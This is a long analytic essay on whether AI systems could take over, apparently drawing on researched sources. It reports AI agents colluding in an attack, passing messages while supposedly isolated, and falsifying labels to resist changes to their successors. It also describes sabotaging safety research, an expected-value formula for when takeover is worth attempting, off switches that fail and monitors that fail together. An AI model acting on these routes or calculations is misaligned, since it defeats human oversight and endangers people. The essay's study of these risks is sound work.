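Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* explains why armed forces might become so dependent on AI. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will need AI to protect them from AI. Software companies already need it to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Eventually every country's military might rely wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run forces. A general who distrusted the system would then have to weigh that against the danger of being defenceless.

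Greenblatt similarly said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that perhaps the most plausible story was one in which "humans give the AIs everything they need". In this story, misaligned systems sabotage the research that would expose them but otherwise behave helpfully. They cure diseases and expand industry, and people are delighted. They wait to act aggressively until AI runs the armies and there are enormous numbers of robots, and even then they may not need to if people never get in their way.

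His second story, the "sudden robot coup", is closer to *Colossus*. The United States and China each build a robot army because they fear each other, and the robots then turn on the people who built them. The robots might win even if they looked weaker than the human forces, because they could coordinate perfectly and use cyberattacks to disrupt the response. Greenblatt also explains why an off switch might not help. Commanders must be able to trigger it remotely, so engineers can't shield the robot from outside signals. But the robot must also be unable to tamper with the switch or block the signal, and it's hard to guarantee both when the robot is clever.

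Other routes would require an AI to do more for itself. Greenblatt describes systems that escape, build up their own industry and then kill most people, and others that invent weapons far beyond anything humans have. He also mentions extraordinary powers of persuasion, but isn't sure they are possible. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman thinks AI could build mechanical armies, seize infrastructure through cyberattacks or threaten mass destruction. He adds that it could offer technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. That would make Lee's secret factory unnecessary, since a government that expected to lose a war might supply the land, permits and workers.

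Shulman's list includes threats and force that an AI might use before people had given it much control. In Cotra's account and the story Greenblatt favours, people hand over nearly everything first, which is harder for Lee and Steckler to answer. Greenblatt says a big source of disagreement is how much thinking alone, without missiles or other physical resources, helps with a takeover. That question matters less as people let AI run more of the physical world.

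Steckler thinks the weakest step in the argument for AI takeover is that armed forces would give up control to AI. Cotra and Greenblatt think the sceptics' weak point is assuming that armed forces would keep control even after a rival country had given it up. Steckler has the better evidence about how armies have behaved so far, but past reforms mostly gave soldiers better tools. AI could make decisions too fast for a person to check, and an army that insisted on checking them might lose.

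### Would smaller disasters bring a response?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt described how ordinary reward hacking could develop into a takeover. In his scenario, companies train their models against every kind of cheating they discover. Cheating becomes rarer, but what remains is more serious and harder to detect. Meanwhile, AI systems do more of the companies' research and more of the world's work. Eventually a team of AIs with a very hard assignment, such as building a better model, finds it easier to seize the company and fake the result than to do what was asked. Other AIs notice and join in.

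The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, wasn't convinced that the AIs would all join. He also thought people would react much earlier. Before a takeover, AI systems would cause billions of dollars of damage, and one might kill a thousand people to raise a company's quarterly profits. Patel hoped that society would then insist on solving the problem before companies went further.

Greenblatt's scenario partly answers this. Companies reduce the cheating just enough to keep their products worth using, and competition discourages them from stopping. An AI watchdog may report a conspiracy, but the people investigating may find it too complicated to understand and decide that nothing is wrong. Greenblatt does not claim that things must go this way, and says he can easily imagine well-behaved systems making their successors more trustworthy.

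The sceptical physicist argues that AI developers need to build systems that don't want to take over before they build systems that could. An AI that wants control but can't win it may try anyway and fail. People would then improve their security and spend more on safety, making the next attempt harder. If defences improve faster than AI does, no system ever becomes strong enough to take over. A critic replied that this only describes an AI that doesn't end the world, and that somebody will then build a more capable one. The physicist answered that the more capable AI would face a better-prepared world.

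The response to the Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. OpenAI locked away the research model, and outside investigators published a detailed account. But by November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models. The attack killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to a disaster on the scale Patel imagined. In most of the stories in which people hand over control, the AI avoids causing such a disaster. Patel's objection is therefore stronger against careless systems than against patient ones.

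### When an attempt would be worth the risk

An AI that might win could still have good reason not to try. Joe Carlsmith describes the conditions under which a rational AI would attempt a takeover. The AI must be able to plan, carry out its plans consistently, and recognise takeover as an option. It must also care about results in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. For example, an AI that cares only about delivering coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year.

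Even then, it must prefer the attempt to the best it could get peacefully. This depends on how much it values control, how well it does by cooperating, how bad failure would be for it, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do, and how likely it is to succeed. Let *S*, *C* and *F* be the values it places on success, cooperation and failure, and let *I* be the cost to it of overcoming its scruples. If its chance of success is *p*, it will try when

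*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *C*

This is equivalent to *p* > (*C* − *F* + *I*)/(*S* − *F*). Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 60, and it has no scruples. It will then try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. The table shows how this threshold moves when one of these invented numbers changes.

| What changes | New value | Chance of success needed |
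|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 60% |
| People treat the AI worse, so cooperation is worth less | *C* = 20 | 20% |
| The AI has moderate scruples | *I* = 25 | 85% |
| The AI has strong scruples | *I* = 50 | No chance is high enough |
| Failure would be much worse for it | *F* = −100 | 80% |
| It has little use for control | *S* = 65 | About 92% |

Weaker scruples lower the threshold, so an AI that needed an 85 per cent chance of success would need only 60 per cent if its scruples disappeared. An easier takeover mainly raises the chance of success towards the threshold, but it can also lower the threshold if the AI finds a gentler method. For example, an AI with moderate scruples about violence might object much less to bribery. If that reduced *I* from 25 to 5, the AI would need only a 65 per cent chance.

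An AI with no scruples needs only a slight preference for control to attempt a takeover if it is almost certain to succeed. For example, if it values control at 61 and cooperation at 60, it will try if its chance of success is above about 98.4 per cent. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments from Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely heavily on assuming that takeover will be this easy and that there will be many ways to do it. If there are many ways, an AI with a rule against lying or killing can look for one that its rule doesn't cover. If there are only a few, developers have a better chance of training it to avoid them all.

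Greenblatt makes a similar point about an AI that only wants a high score. It could hack into the company, change the score and stop there. But if it could also take over the world easily, it might do so to keep its options open. Security is therefore valuable even against systems with modest aims, because a real risk of failure gives them a reason not to attempt a takeover.

Carlsmith's framework assumes that the AI weighs its options roughly according to the formula, which he says is far from obvious. A real system might start by seeking slightly more freedom or computing power and only later consider taking control. The agents at OpenAI joined the attack partly because other agents encouraged them, and a calculation made by one agent alone could leave out that kind of influence.

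The AI must also decide when to act. Greenblatt thinks that, besides fear of replacement, impatience or an expectation that people will improve their defences could make it act early. He hopes developers can improve their safeguards faster than AI improves, so that a hostile system's chances get worse with time. The system would then have to either act when it was likely to lose or keep doing useful work. If safeguards improve more slowly than AI does, it has good reason to wait.

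### Rivals and allies

Many AI systems will exist at once, and people could use loyal ones to defend against a hostile one. The sceptical physicist imagines a world with a thousand safe systems for every equally powerful rogue. Progress in AI would then make the defenders more capable along with the rogue, so it wouldn't by itself make takeover more likely.

Rivals can also provoke early takeover attempts, because an AI that expects one of them to replace it soon has little to lose. If cooperation were worth only 5 to it, by the earlier formula it would try even with a 10 per cent chance of success. One reader doubted that the warning from a failed attempt would help much, because people would already be close to safety if the replacement were trustworthy, and would have little time to act if it were hostile. The warning would be most useful if developers hadn't yet built the replacement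 and could still change how they trained it.

Rivals keep each other in check only while they are roughly equal. Planned Obsolescence warns that a company a few months ahead could gain an enormous lead once AI greatly speeds up AI research. We might then have "to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." One suggested remedy is a law requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would let others keep up. But a closer race leaves each company less time for safety work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mainly about people using AI to seize power, advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would also make it harder for one misaligned model to control everything.

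The number of defenders matters less than whether they would fail together. Suppose ten AI monitors watch a system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of siding with it. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten side with it is one in ten billion. If the monitors are copies of one model with the same hidden disposition, that probability could be as high as one in ten. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model.

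Models from different companies behave differently, as Lynch and colleagues found in their sabotage tests. But companies train their models in broadly similar ways, and in the tests of peer preservation, models protected other models without being told to. In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) discusses the Hugging Face attack and worries that AI systems are better than people at coordinating and much faster.

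AI systems with different aims need not fight each other or us. One of Carlsmith's readers observed that almost no one on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. AI systems might do better by trading with people and obeying the law than by fighting. The reader was much less worried about AI that became rich and powerful lawfully. But such an AI would still have taken over if people couldn't reverse an outcome they didn't want.

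A willingness to bargain could also make a takeover easier, because hostile systems can bargain with each other. Planned Obsolescence suggests that misaligned military AIs in the United States and China might cooperate against both governments even if they had different goals. Suppose each values full control at 100, half of it at 50, obedience at 30 and failure at 0. If one rebels alone, the other helps to defeat it, so it has a 10 per cent chance of success and an expected value of 10, which is less than it gets by obeying. If they rebel together and agree to share control, they might have an 80 per cent chance, which gives each an expected value of 40, more than it gets by obeying. Colossus and Guardian were built to protect rival countries, and once they joined forces, neither government could use its machine against the other.

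To make such a deal, the two AIs would need a way to communicate and a reason to trust each other. If a government offered a reward worth 45 to whichever AI reported the plan first, each would do better by informing on the other than by going ahead. Governments could also restrict and monitor contact between the systems, although the agents at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages when they were supposed to be isolated. A report would help only if people could check it and could still switch the systems off. An army that depended on the accused AI for its defence might not dare to switch it off.

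## What the analogies carry over and what they leave out

*Colossus* helps viewers imagine two rival machines joining forces, but it isn't evidence of how likely that is. Both sides make similar objections to each other's comparisons. Sceptics say that the fear of a takeover comes from films, or from the history of animals and empires, in which no engineers trained or tested the winners beforehand. People who fear a takeover reply that sceptics compare AI to electricity, which cannot plan.

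### What a story can show

Yudkowsky expects disaster, but he has objected to arguing from films for more than twenty years. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces his name for the mistake to a talk he gave in 2003. In a later essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argues that even the most careful science fiction writer is not making a forecast. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to settle every detail, even the colour of the heroine's earrings. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance of all ten being right is 1 in 1,024. People then give the whole bundle a short name, such as *The Matrix*, and debate it as if it were a single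 possibility.

Yudkowsky also thinks films narrow the debate. People who start from *The Matrix* ask who would win a war between humans and robots, and forget to ask what other kinds of mind engineers could build. He complains that journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. The question "C-3PO or Colossus?" has the same fault because it leaves out every future that resembles neither, including the one Greenblatt finds most plausible, in which helpful systems slowly become indispensable.

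The writer Matthew Butterick calls a related mistake the "Skynet fallacy", after the military computer in the *Terminator* films. In *Domination*, he argues that film-makers design their machines to be interesting to watch, which makes the machines inherently unlikely. An AI that wanted to win would have more efficient options than building humanoid soldiers. He is right about the soldiers, but his general rule goes too far. If film-makers choose plots without regard to how likely they are, a film shouldn't change our estimate of whether its plot could happen. Someone who dismisses takeover because it sounds like a film is also reasoning from fiction. Butterick finds HAL 9000 believable, because HAL can't move around and has to work through the ship's systems and the astronauts' trust.

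In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias defends the films for their story about Skynet rather than their androids with shotguns. In the first film, Skynet has the job of defending the country against threats and decides that all people are threats. In the second, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to shut it down. Like Russell's coffee robot, Skynet resists being switched off. It fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Yglesias also likes the third film's premise that destroying one research project only delays Skynet, because rival armed forces will keep paying for similar work.

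Yglesias quotes a Facebook researcher, Edward Grefenstette, who told the BBC that the all-powerful AI of such films is "not going to happen". The BBC's article compared the films to *Jaws*, which gave many people a false idea of sharks. Yglesias answers that the article mostly shows that chess programs aren't Skynet, which nobody disputes. The best case for the films is that they put an argument in a form millions of people can follow. Viewers still need other evidence for each step of the argument, such as the claim that a real system would have a goal that gave it a reason to stay switched on.

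### What Colossus gets right and wrong

Colossus is at least as much a story about the machine's makers as about machine ambition. They connected it to the missiles and gave up the ability to turn it off before they had seen how it would behave. Even a sceptic like Lee, who wants to keep AI out of weapons, could cite the film in his support.

The film resembles the real worry in some ways. Colossus has an open-ended goal, treats correction as an obstacle, and exists because two governments feared each other. But Forbin could have found his mistake by thinking harder about an instruction he wrote himself. Developers who train a model have no such instruction to reread, so in this respect they are worse off than he was.

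People are also unlikely to hand over control in a single day. The film's obvious lesson, to keep an off switch, is correct, but the switch wouldn't be enough for an army that had come to depend on its AI.

Colossus is also a poor model of a patient machine, because it announces its rule in a broadcast. That works in a film, but it would be foolish for a system that people could still stop. Butterick expects an AI that dominates people to show no signs of it for a long time and to keep them content with gifts, as many dictators have done. If so, people waiting for a threatening broadcast could miss the takeover.

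The film is less bleak than MIRI's forecast in that Colossus needs people alive, because its goal is peace among them. A machine whose goal had nothing to do with people would not have this reason to spare them.

### What C-3PO leaves out

C-3PO is a single droid, so if he picked up a dangerous habit, only one droid would be dangerous. A company runs many copies of the same model at once, and all of them may share a fault, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably did. But copying also helps the people in charge, because they can run a thousand copies through the same test and retrain the model if they don't like the results.

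C-3PO's character is also more stable than a model's, because screenwriters keep it consistent. A language model can produce many characters, and the polite assistant is only the one its developers trained most. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scene where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved considerably more when the scene gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that a new name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. Customers can give a model any name, so its good temperament is reassuring only if it persists through such changes.

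The restraining bolt makes it harder to cite C-3PO as proof that machines are naturally docile, because droid owners in *Star Wars* who use bolts evidently don't count on docility. Their practice is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to control a system without relying on its aims than to LeCun and Zador's confidence that a machine will have no urge to dominate.

Whether obedience is good also depends on the owner. C-3PO interprets for the gangster Jabba as dutifully as for anyone else. Butterick similarly sees no real difference between a robot that fires a rifle and an AI that picks targets for a human gunner. A perfectly obedient AI would never take over by itself, but it could help a dictator take over. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse harmful orders. But a droid with enough principle to refuse Jabba might also refuse an owner who wanted to change its principles,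 as some Claude models did when they falsified labels to protect later models' refusals.

### Evolution as a trainer

Both sides argue from evolution. LeCun and Zador use it to explain why people crave power and why machines need not. Yudkowsky uses it to show that a mind can know what it was made to do and still want something else. Others make the same point with birth control, and a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that very few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can.

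In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the comparison as untestable. They wrote the piece for the website of their AI company, Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their objection still deserves a reply.

Training resembles evolution in selecting by results without inspecting the motives behind them. But evolution worked on genes, which specify a brain only roughly, whereas a training program adjusts every value in the network directly. Developers can also add new training if they notice a wrong goal in time, while nobody was overseeing evolution to make such a correction when people invented contraception. These differences should make a gap between the intended goal and the learned one smaller or easier to correct, although the people who rate a model's outputs can't see its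 motives either.

The comparison with evolution also supports a milder conclusion than pessimists usually draw. Most people still want sex, many want children, and there are over eight billion of us. A machine whose aims matched ours that loosely would be a serious problem, but it might not want us gone. Pessimists can answer that the match got worse once technology let people have sex without having children, and that a superintelligence would have many more such options. Evolution shows that selection can produce a capable mind with the wrong aims, but we can't infer from a single case how often it will.

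### Apes, conquered peoples and livestock

Russell's "gorilla problem", which Butterick quotes from *Human Compatible*, is about what happens to the less capable species. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line around ten million years ago, and today gorillas have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". People did not need to hate gorillas for this to happen. A reader commenting on Yglesias's essay makes the same point about frogs and mice, which people wipe out because they are in the way, and concludes that machines will inevitably replace us and that we shouldn't be sad about it.

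That conclusion depends on ignoring that people can choose which traits to strengthen in AI, test it, and keep the means to switch it off, none of which apes did with early humans. The two sides disagree about whether people can use these advantages well enough, and the history of apes can't settle that. LeCun and Zador would add that humans had inherited an urge to dominate as well as large brains. The comparison does support the narrower claim that if AI became far more capable than people, had aims of its own and could no longer be corrected, our future would depend on those aims.

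A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, mentioned what happened "when the Europeans encountered the native peoples of North America". The example shows that the larger population doesn't always win. Small groups of newcomers with better weapons gained ground partly through local allies, and Shulman imagines an AI recruiting countries in a similar way. But European diseases killed enormous numbers of native people, the settlers had farms, bodies and steady reinforcements, and the conquest still took centuries. An AI would start out on computers that people own, power and repair, which is why Lee doubts it could win. The comparison would fit better in a world that already had robot armies and automated factories.

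Butterick prefers to compare people to livestock. He fears an entity that could turn him into an animal "grazing in its pasture", not one that is merely cleverer than he is, since he meets such people at work. The entity might even be stupid. He imagines something like an out-of-control advertising network that makes people angrier and more foolish because this serves its purpose. Like a tornado hitting a house, it would be indifferent to the harm it did. It would use people to do its physical work because they are plentiful and easy to manipulate.

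This analogy fits the present better than the gorilla one, because AI still needs people to maintain its hardware. But unlike a farmer, who can plan how to keep a herd from escaping, a stupid network can't plan how to stop people from changing it. Facebook, for example, changed its software without a struggle. Butterick expects the AI to be everywhere before anyone notices, which would make it very hard to control. That would be a loss of control, but not necessarily a takeover.

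Usefulness is also poor protection in the long run. Farmers kept horses for work until they had tractors. If robots learned to maintain data centres, an AI that had kept people for their labour would lose its reason to keep them.

### Companies and electricity

Corporations are probably the closest existing thing to a powerful agent that isn't a person. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a misaligned AI that likes succeeding at tasks and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. It compares the AI to a chief executive who "complies with regulations only insofar as he must" and dreams of their removal. Omohundro also thought his argument about drives applied to companies.

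Sceptics can use the same comparison, since companies can do things that no individual can and have pursued profit for centuries without overthrowing humanity. A reader of Lee's newsletter who calls corporations "slow AI" also questions the assumption that an AI would be aligned with itself. Individual people often aren't, and departments in large companies often undermine each other. An AI made up of many agents might have similar trouble carrying out a long conspiracy.

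How reassuring the company analogy is depends on who works there. Human employees can refuse an order, resign or call the police, and Lee relies on such people to expose a secret weapons factory. A company staffed by copies of one model might have no one like that. Few of the agents in close contact with each other held back from the Hugging Face attack.

Two arguments compare AI to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity to show how slowly a powerful technology can spread, and AI Futures Project disputes that AI will spread as slowly. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, points out that an unregulated electricity market would cause a great deal of pollution and death, yet we don't call people who want to regulate it "electricity doomers". His argument holds whether or not AI behaves like electricity, because it is only about what we should call people who want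 rules.

The comparison with electricity fails as an argument that people will stay in control of AI. An electric current can kill an electrician, but it can't locate the fuse and work out how to keep it from blowing. Engineers can make electricity safe by studying how it fails, but to make an agent safe they also have to consider what it will do once it has learned about their precautions.

### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

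Films may influence the future even if they prove nothing about it, because developers train language models on text that includes decades of stories about murderous computers. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) warned that a model that learns to predict such text might adopt the bad goals it describes. His warning covered forecasts and research papers as well as fiction.

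He told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was "pretty hypothetical" but that the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that models tend to misbehave in ways people had already described online. Perhaps those people predicted well, or perhaps researchers find only what they look for. But at least one case looks like imitation. Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, and Anthropic had to train this behavior out.

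AI Futures Project had a stake in the question because critics had accused it of teaching AI to misbehave by publishing a takeover scenario. It replied that later training matters much more than stories. Claude seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, for example, although most internet text comes from people who care less about animals. Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents that said it often cheats. Claude then cheated more, but later training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

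In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI and of villains such as HAL. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly or well. They asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented dilemmas, each with one good and one bad option. Only some of the dilemmas matched the added documents.

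| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, matching dilemmas | Bad choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI does seem to have made these models worse, but adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The harm from adding bad examples was small and didn't extend to new dilemmas. After the usual training for chat, the model given extra bad examples even made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The added documents included news reports, research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect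 of fiction.

OpenAI then trained a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, on the same documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the documents changed the model's answers to Tice and colleagues' dilemmas in the expected direction, but less than in the smaller model. After training in reasoning, most of the effect disappeared in more realistic tests. On average, models trained on documents about good AI, bad AI or neither behaved much the same when they worked as agents. On one chat test, the model trained on documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on documents about good AI. OpenAI cautions that it may have used too few documents or added them too late in training.

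Anthropic got a more lasting improvement. *Teaching Claude why* reports that models first trained on documents about Claude's principles and other high-quality examples kept their lead through later reinforcement learning. This may not conflict with OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's later training was meant to make the model harmless, whereas OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding and reasoning and deliberately left out safety.

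Kutasov and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation for the blackmail in Anthropic's fictional office, and think Claude most likely learned the role from science fiction. Its safety training was mostly conversations and included almost nothing about working as an agent, so it had little else to guide it. Training on stories about admirable AIs significantly reduced such misconduct, even without the documents about Claude's principles.

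That shows good stories can help, but it doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem. Anthropic was less careful on social media, where it named "internet text that portrays AI as evil" as the original source, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. In October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an article that had treated science fiction as a proven cause. The article now calls it the researchers' preferred hypothesis.

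Stories without any machines can have a similar effect. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults a helpful adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When the training set had none of these 100 stories, the rate for rude users was 0.9 per cent.

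The model also copied characters more when they resembled a helpful assistant. If that holds for fictional robots, the courteous HAL may be a worse influence than the Terminator. The researchers used a small, concentrated set of stories late in training, so a single novel in a huge body of text probably matters much less. But removing every robot story would still leave many stories about servants who take revenge.

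Changing the training text is a limited remedy. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding documents about good AI did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that synthetic documents did not prevent the wider misalignment that can follow when models learn to reward hack. Some misconduct also looks nothing like science fiction, such as the altered company records that Lynch and colleagues found.

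People who fear a takeover have another reason to doubt that editing the training text would solve the problem. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* cautiously supports excluding stories about psychotic machines from training, but not explanations of instrumental convergence, because a model could learn the same principles from almost anything else it reads. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that fictional AIs often behave badly because doing so makes sense given their goals, and that real ones would do so for the same reason. A model that had never read about a rebellious robot could still work out that being switched off would prevent it from finishing a task, even one as simple as fetching coffee.

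## How likely is takeover, and how the estimates are built

Someone who calls an AI takeover unlikely may mean that its chance is one in ten or one in a thousand. No AI takeover has happened, so we can't use past cases to work out which is closer. People who offer a number either divide the event into steps and multiply their guesses for the probability of each, or give a single overall guess. They often have different events in mind, so similar numbers may not be comparable.

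### Carlsmith's six premises

To calculate how much language agents might reduce the risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used the last four premises of a six-premise argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument has a deadline of 2070 and concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The numbers in the last two columns are invented for illustration and are not forecasts.

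| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Sceptical example | Pessimistic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 95% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
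| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.15% | about 62.5% |

Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise is that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work, much as Drexler hoped. On the third, he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the situation. He is much less sure that it would be very difficult to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot, and the threat of lawsuits or regulation should deter people from using systems they don't trust. But a dangerous system might be so profitable that somebody uses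 it anyway.

The fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and provoke a response, but also expects the least careful developers to go ahead and put pressure on the rest. He sees a very big difference between damage on that scale and the loss of all human power. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents, so a frightening AI failure might bring restrictions that seem out of the question today. He still gives the fifth premise 40 per cent, because a world that had let things get that bad would already be in serious trouble.

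The fifth premise describes a takeover, and the sixth adds a judgement about how bad it would be. Carlsmith's probability of takeover alone is therefore the product of the first five, about 5.4 per cent. Neither number is a probability of extinction, since people could survive a takeover, as most do under Colossus.

Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on the final figure. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes to two premises are enough to double the original figure. If the probability of the third rises from 40 to 60 per cent and that of the fifth from 40 to 55, the product is about 10.6 per cent.

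### Which premises people disagree about

The pessimistic example gives a risk about 420 times as high as the sceptical one, and nearly all of the difference comes from premises three, four and five. These cover whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, whether unsafe ones will do great damage, and whether people will fail to contain that damage. Giving each of the other three premises a probability of 100% would only double Carlsmith's estimate, while doing the same for these three would raise it nearly tenfold.

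The first two premises have also become easier to accept since 2021, now that companies sell AI agents. If both were certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's probabilities would multiply to about 10 per cent, the figure Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from.

Some people still expect AI to stall. Common Dreams quotes the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is the people who control the technology. Carlsmith's first premise could be true even if she is right about superintelligence, because it requires only systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks.

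*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, sorts sceptics by the step they reject. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence isn't coming, "why-skeptics" think it won't want to take over, and "how-skeptics" think it won't be able to. "Solvabilists" expect researchers to remove the danger in time. "Anthropociders" would welcome a takeover, so they reject Carlsmith's sixth premise. The post notes that partial doubts about several steps can multiply to a low overall risk, but that many sceptics rely on a clear position on one issue.

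A sceptic's estimate is more sensitive to new evidence about a premise if it relies on doubting that premise alone. The sceptic in the table doubts three premises. If new evidence raised the probability of the fifth premise from 10 to 40 per cent, the sceptic's overall estimate would rise from about 0.15 to 0.6 per cent. Someone else could reach the same 0.15 per cent by accepting all of Carlsmith's other numbers and giving the fifth premise only about 1.2 per cent. The same evidence would raise that person's estimate to 5 per cent.

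A low estimate doesn't always reflect confidence in AI or in people. The post cites a British poll that asked people who put the risk below 1 per cent to explain why. Sixty-one per cent said something else would destroy civilisation first, while about a third said AI wouldn't be able to defeat humanity and about a third said it wouldn't want to.

### How multiplication can mislead

Yudkowsky calls one common mistake the Multiple Stage Fallacy. A person divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability because a high one would feel overconfident, and multiplies them to get a tiny probability for the event. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the following year.

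One cause of the mistake is that people find it hard to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier premises turned out to be true. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises each independently have an 80 per cent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who considers each premise separately will give it 45 per cent and get a product of about 9 per cent. The right answer is about 26 per cent, because if the third premise is true, AI is probably hard to control. The probability of the fourth should then rise to 72 per cent and, if that is also true, the probability of the fifth to 79 per cent.

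The estimate also depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. A cautious person who gives every premise a probability of 90 per cent gets an overall probability of 53 per cent from six premises but only 28 per cent from twelve, even if both lists describe the same event.

Carlsmith acknowledges these biases. He adds that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than for profit, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak confirmation, because he was used to the longer version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

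A list of steps can also make speculation look like measurement. Insurers base the probabilities they multiply on records of fires and burglaries, but nobody has such records for Carlsmith's premises. If each of his six numbers were one and a half times the correct value, their product would be about eleven times the correct value, which would be below half a per cent.

Carlsmith has two broader doubts. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. The people he talks to most about AI risk are also his friends and colleagues, and they are far more worried about it than most people. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities but admits that this is difficult.

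Replacing the steps with one overall guess wouldn't remove these problems. The steps would still have to happen, and we would no longer see how much the guess relied on each of them. Carlsmith's list is useful mainly because it lets a critic say which number is wrong and why. For example, Thorstad's criticism of the strong form of instrumental convergence is a reason to assign lower probabilities to the premises about power-seeking, but it doesn't affect whether developers can build capable agents.

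### What the stated numbers refer to

Most of the numbers in the news are overall guesses, and many are about extinction. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed that it could kill everyone, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, this was his personal view, not Anthropic's official estimate, and he considers the risk from current models low. He worries about superintelligence, which he says Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align.

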